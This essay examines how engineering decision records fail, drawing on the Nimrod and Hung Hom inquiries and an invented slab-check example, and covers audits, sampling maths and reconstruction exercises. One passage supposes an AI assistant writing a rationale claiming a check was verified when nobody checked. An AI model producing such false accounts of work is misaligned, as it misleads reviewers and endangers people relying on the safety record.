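The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence team then completed it, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the Haddon-Cave review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", and the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

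BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that when the company handed over the documents, it deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the ministry's team later classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

A signature can also follow a review that was merely poor. Building Engineer's *Incompetent engineer submitted inadequate designs* describes plans to add storeys to a building. A chartered engineer at the design firm had apparently reviewed two of the resubmissions, but those resubmissions still did not justify the design. The signature alone would not show whether the engineer missed the errors or never looked for them.

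The Nimrod documents also show how a doubt can get lost in a large file. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised military safety cases for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He thought some were long partly to justify the bill and partly for their "thud factor". He wanted them shortened, renamed "risk cases", and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

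A long record can mislead even if nobody intends it to. CROSS UK report 1210 describes a design for garden-height retaining walls that came with more than 40 pages of computer output. A chartered engineer who checked the design found that the walls could overturn. An AI assistant can produce 40 pages in minutes, so length is now even weaker evidence of care. A firm can ask for unresolved doubts to be listed on the first page, though someone still has to decide which doubts belong there.

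### Split decisions and undeclared AI

Any threshold for fuller records gives people a reason to stay below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring. Suppose the invented firm requires a full record whenever someone changes a slab's depth by more than 25 mm. Four changes of 25 mm would take the effective depth from 360 mm to 260 mm without requiring a full record. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change from the last version that had a full record, but only if its software links all four changes to the same slab.

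Mistakes can reveal undeclared AI use. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after a university researcher noticed references to works that did not exist. The original report had not mentioned AI, but the corrected version disclosed that the team had used a language model. Readers can easily look up a reference to see whether it exists. A slab depth copied from a chatbot is harder to catch because it looks like any other number.

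Engineers may also be tempted to have an AI system write the rationale. Marsh could ask the assistant to fill in the reasons for accepting its own slab check. It might well write "The effective depth was verified against the current drawing" even if nobody had checked, because good engineering records often contain such sentences. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem among people. He wrote that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking", and that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some military safety cases.

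Engineers may reasonably use AI to tidy a note they have dictated. A colleague can test whether the reasons in the note are the engineer's own by asking the engineer to explain the decision aloud a few days later, without the record. A good explanation doesn't prove that they are, because the engineer may have learned them from the AI-written note.

### Why completeness targets make this worse

A firm worried about gaps may set a target, such as 95% of fields filled in, but this gives people a reason to enter something false rather than leave a field blank. Suppose Marsh can honestly complete 11 of the 13 fields in the invented example record, which is 85%. Typing "checked" in the other two would raise the score to 100% and meet the target, but make the record less reliable.

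English ambulance services provide good evidence that targets can distort records. In the early 2000s, they had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a 2006 article on targets and gaming, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described a service that recorded many arrivals just inside eight minutes and far fewer just outside. Inspectors found that some services had "corrected" their times.

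The evidence on records of software and AI systems is more anecdotal. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues reported seeing people make mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reverse them after the audit. The survey did not measure how common this practice was.

If someone at Hung Hom had compared the number of forms with the number of concrete pours each month, the gap would have been obvious early on. A firm should therefore count missing records and find out why they are missing, but keep the count out of bonuses and appraisals. Managers will still feel some pressure to improve any number their superiors see.

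### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

The simplest defence against retrospective entries is to record information during the work. MTR has since moved its inspection forms to an online system. For the invented slab, the approval software could timestamp each entry automatically and label any made after the work. But people can still type false entries on time, and the software has to accept late entries because building sites sometimes lose their internet connection.

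Comparing records with independent evidence can expose a false entry or make up for a missing one. At Hung Hom, surviving forms, photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages together confirmed nearly all the essential inspections in the approach tunnels, though not in the sidings. Hartmann and Hansford still regarded this evidence as second-best.

When investigators opened up parts of the station's concrete, they could not find properly installed shear reinforcement in some places. Photographs from construction showed workers fixing this kind of steel, but the commission could not be sure that the photographs were taken in the same places. A photograph is much more useful if the camera app records its location and the gridline is visible.

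Review times can show which approvals deserve a closer look. Someone who approves 30 column checks in four minutes cannot have compared each depth with a drawing in that time, though they may have done so earlier on paper. A reviewer who knows that the software measures time can also leave the window open while doing something else. Looking for unusual patterns across a team and asking what happened is safer than ranking engineers by their review times.

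Protected reporting can reveal what no log contains, such as a manager's request to backdate a form. Livesey says CROSS has published anonymous accounts of safety problems for twenty years. Its methods come from a scheme NASA developed for American aviation. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) says confidentiality lets people report problems without worrying about colleagues, clients or insurance.

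The same confidentiality means someone who reads about a faulty slab cannot find out which building it is in, so a firm also needs its own reporting channel that leads to a recheck. In a small team, colleagues may guess who made the report. Reports can also be wrong, and the commission found that some accounts of bar-cutting at Hung Hom were greatly exaggerated.

Random audits do not depend on anyone speaking up. Government consultants monitored the Hung Hom project but maintained that auditing the inspection forms was not part of their job. The government disagreed. Hartmann and Hansford thought an audit might well have prevented the difficulties their inquiry faced.

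An audit is useful only if the auditor looks beyond the forms. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector who complained to an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". An auditor of the slab check should open the current drawing and look at the log of files that Marsh opened. The auditor should arrive unannounced and examine earlier versions of the record, in case someone has edited it to look better for the audit.

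### How many records to audit

Suppose a share *f* of a firm's records is false, and the auditor recognises a false record with probability *r*. The chance that an audit of *n* randomly chosen records exposes at least one is

1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are false and the auditor recognises every false record they check, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 59 records. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%.

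| Records that are false | False records the auditor recognises | Chance that 59 checks expose one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | All | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 26% | 598 |

The formula assumes a large set of records, but a small firm needs only slightly fewer checks. The invented firm writes 300 notes and full records a year. If 15 of them were false, an auditor who recognised every false one would still need to check 54 instead of 59. At half an hour each, 59 checks would take about 30 hours, more than half the time the firm spends writing the records.

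The audit is good at detecting repeated falsification but would probably miss an isolated case. If just one of the firm's 2,000 yearly decisions had a false record, a sample of 59 would have only a 3% chance of including it. Finding no false records in 59 checks is consistent with a false-record rate of almost 5%, or almost 10% if the auditor recognises only half of the false records sampled.

Firms rarely know *r*, the share of falsified records that auditors catch, but they can estimate it by mixing some falsified records into the sample and removing them after the audit. If an auditor catches 10 of 20 planted records, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming auditors catch everything.

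### A reconstruction exercise

An audit tests whether entries are true, while a reconstruction exercise tests whether outsiders can explain a past decision from the record alone. A firm can run the exercise as follows.

1. Draw a decision at random from the event log, at least six months after sign-off. If its record turns out to be poor, keep it in the exercise.
2. Ask each person who took part in the decision to write down what they remember, before they discuss it with anyone.
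3. Give the record, and nothing else, to two engineers from outside the project. They work separately for up to two hours and may not phone anyone.
4. Have them answer the ten questions an investigator would ask, and cite the entry that supports each answer. They may answer "impossible to tell".
5. Have an independent person compare their answers with the participants' accounts and with other evidence, such as the drawing register. People misremember, so documents from the time usually count for more.
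6. Score each answer as right, wrong or impossible. If the outsider can answer only part of a question, score it as impossible. Leave out any question whose true answer nobody can establish.

A wrong answer is worse than no answer, because it could mislead a real investigation. The outsiders should therefore not fill gaps in the record by assuming what usually happens. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of 30 incidents with AI coding agents, marks a step as unknown where public reports left it out.

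Some right answers will be lucky guesses. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding about tests in which AI models must identify the step that made an agent fail. On existing tests, always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time. To allow for guessing, the firm can ask a third engineer to answer the same questions using only the drawing and the sign-off. The record deserves credit only for how much better the first two engineers do than the third.

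### Running it on the slab

Suppose the invented firm runs the exercise six months after Marsh approved the slab check. The outsiders receive the 13-field record, but not Marsh's review form, the notes on working conditions or the drawing register. The table gives one outsider's results, which are also invented.

| Question | Outsider's answer | What the other evidence shows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
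| Is there a record where there should be? | Yes, for column D4 | The same | Right |
| What did the team decide, and for which stage? | No shear reinforcement in the finished building | The same | Right |
| Which inputs, and were they current? | Revision B, which was current | Revision C had replaced it a week earlier | Wrong |
| Who or what carried out each step? | The assistant calculated, Marsh approved | The same | Right |
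| What other results were there? | None that conflicted | The same | Right |
| What did each check cover? | The arithmetic, not the drawing | The same | Right |
| Could the checker have found an input error? | Impossible to tell without knowing the time available | About six minutes per column, enough to open the drawing | Impossible |
| What warnings came up? | None | The reply named a superseded drawing | Wrong |
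| Who accepted it, and what had they looked at? | Marsh; impossible to tell how much of the reply Marsh read | The result and the calculation, not the list of files | Impossible |
| What changed later? | Nothing after sign-off | The same | Right |

The outsider answers six questions correctly and two incorrectly, and cannot answer the other two. Both wrong answers occurred because the record names revision B but does not show that a newer revision existed, and the outsider made the same assumption as Marsh. If the software also recorded the latest revision available at the time of the check, a reader could probably answer both questions correctly. Attaching the review form and the notes on working conditions would provide the answers to the two unanswered questions. None of these changes would require Marsh to write anything more.

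In this case the comparison also shows that the slab is unsafe. The firm must immediately tell the client and recheck column D4 and the nine other columns that relied on revision B. It should decide in advance who will do this, because the people running an exercise may hesitate to report a real danger.

Each exercise would take about six hours of staff time, so four a year would take 24. A firm could game the exercises too, by coaching the participants or replacing an awkward decision with a tidier one. Someone outside the firm, such as the client, should therefore make the random draw.

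### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how accurately people can reconstruct an AI-assisted engineering decision from its record alone. The closest measurement predates modern AI and comes from Karsenty's *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (1996), which studied designers who were reusing an earlier mechanical design and had documents giving the reasons behind it. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, according to *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997). But the designers were asking about what they needed for new work, and an investigator would ask different questions. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of such research in software, found that many projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

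Researchers have also staged an accident and had people investigate it. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out a day in a warehouse, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the wearer lift things. He got into a scuffle in which a colleague fell, and later collapsed while lifting boxes alone. Two investigators who had not seen any of this inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and read the exoskeleton's data log.

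The investigators were confident about the second accident because every reading in the log had dropped to zero when the exoskeleton lost power. The researchers had planned that power cut, so they knew the investigators' answer was correct. The investigators could not tell whether the wearer had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, but a fault had stopped it from recording data from the muscle sensors. The study shows how one missing type of data can leave a question open. It cannot show how often a record is sufficient, because it covered only one staged day and its two investigators could also interview witnesses.

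Work on AI agents has mostly tested whether other AI models can diagnose a failure from its log. Canale and Soulis gave models the full logs of 62 failed runs, in which agents had done office tasks for a simulated online shop. For each run, the model chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the run to that point, made the change and let the agent continue. To exclude lucky recoveries, they subtracted the success rate of reruns in which the agent repeated its original action. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but five of the runs could not be repaired by any model. A repair can work without identifying the original cause, however. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record does not establish why a run failed.

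The missing experiment would combine a staged project with the scoring used in the reconstruction exercise. Engineers would use an AI assistant to check slabs for a hypothetical building. Researchers would plant superseded drawings and other errors in some of the checks, and film the screens to see what each engineer actually did. Months later, engineers from other firms would try to explain the decisions. Researchers would randomly give each of them an event log, a log with a short note, a full record, or only the drawing and the sign-off.

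The main result would be how often the engineers correctly identified what had gone wrong, or that nothing had. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% between two kinds of record, the researchers would need roughly 90 reconstructions of each kind. With four kinds, that means 60 engineers reconstructing six decisions each, or somewhat more, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The researchers should also measure wrong answers and the time taken, since a full record might help people find the cause but take too long to read.

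In a second part, researchers could falsify some of the records by backdating entries, copying reasons and using AI to write rationales. Engineers acting as auditors would try to identify the false records, first using the records alone and then with the drawing register and event log as well. The results would give firms a measured value of *r* for each kind of false record and show how much the extra evidence improves it.
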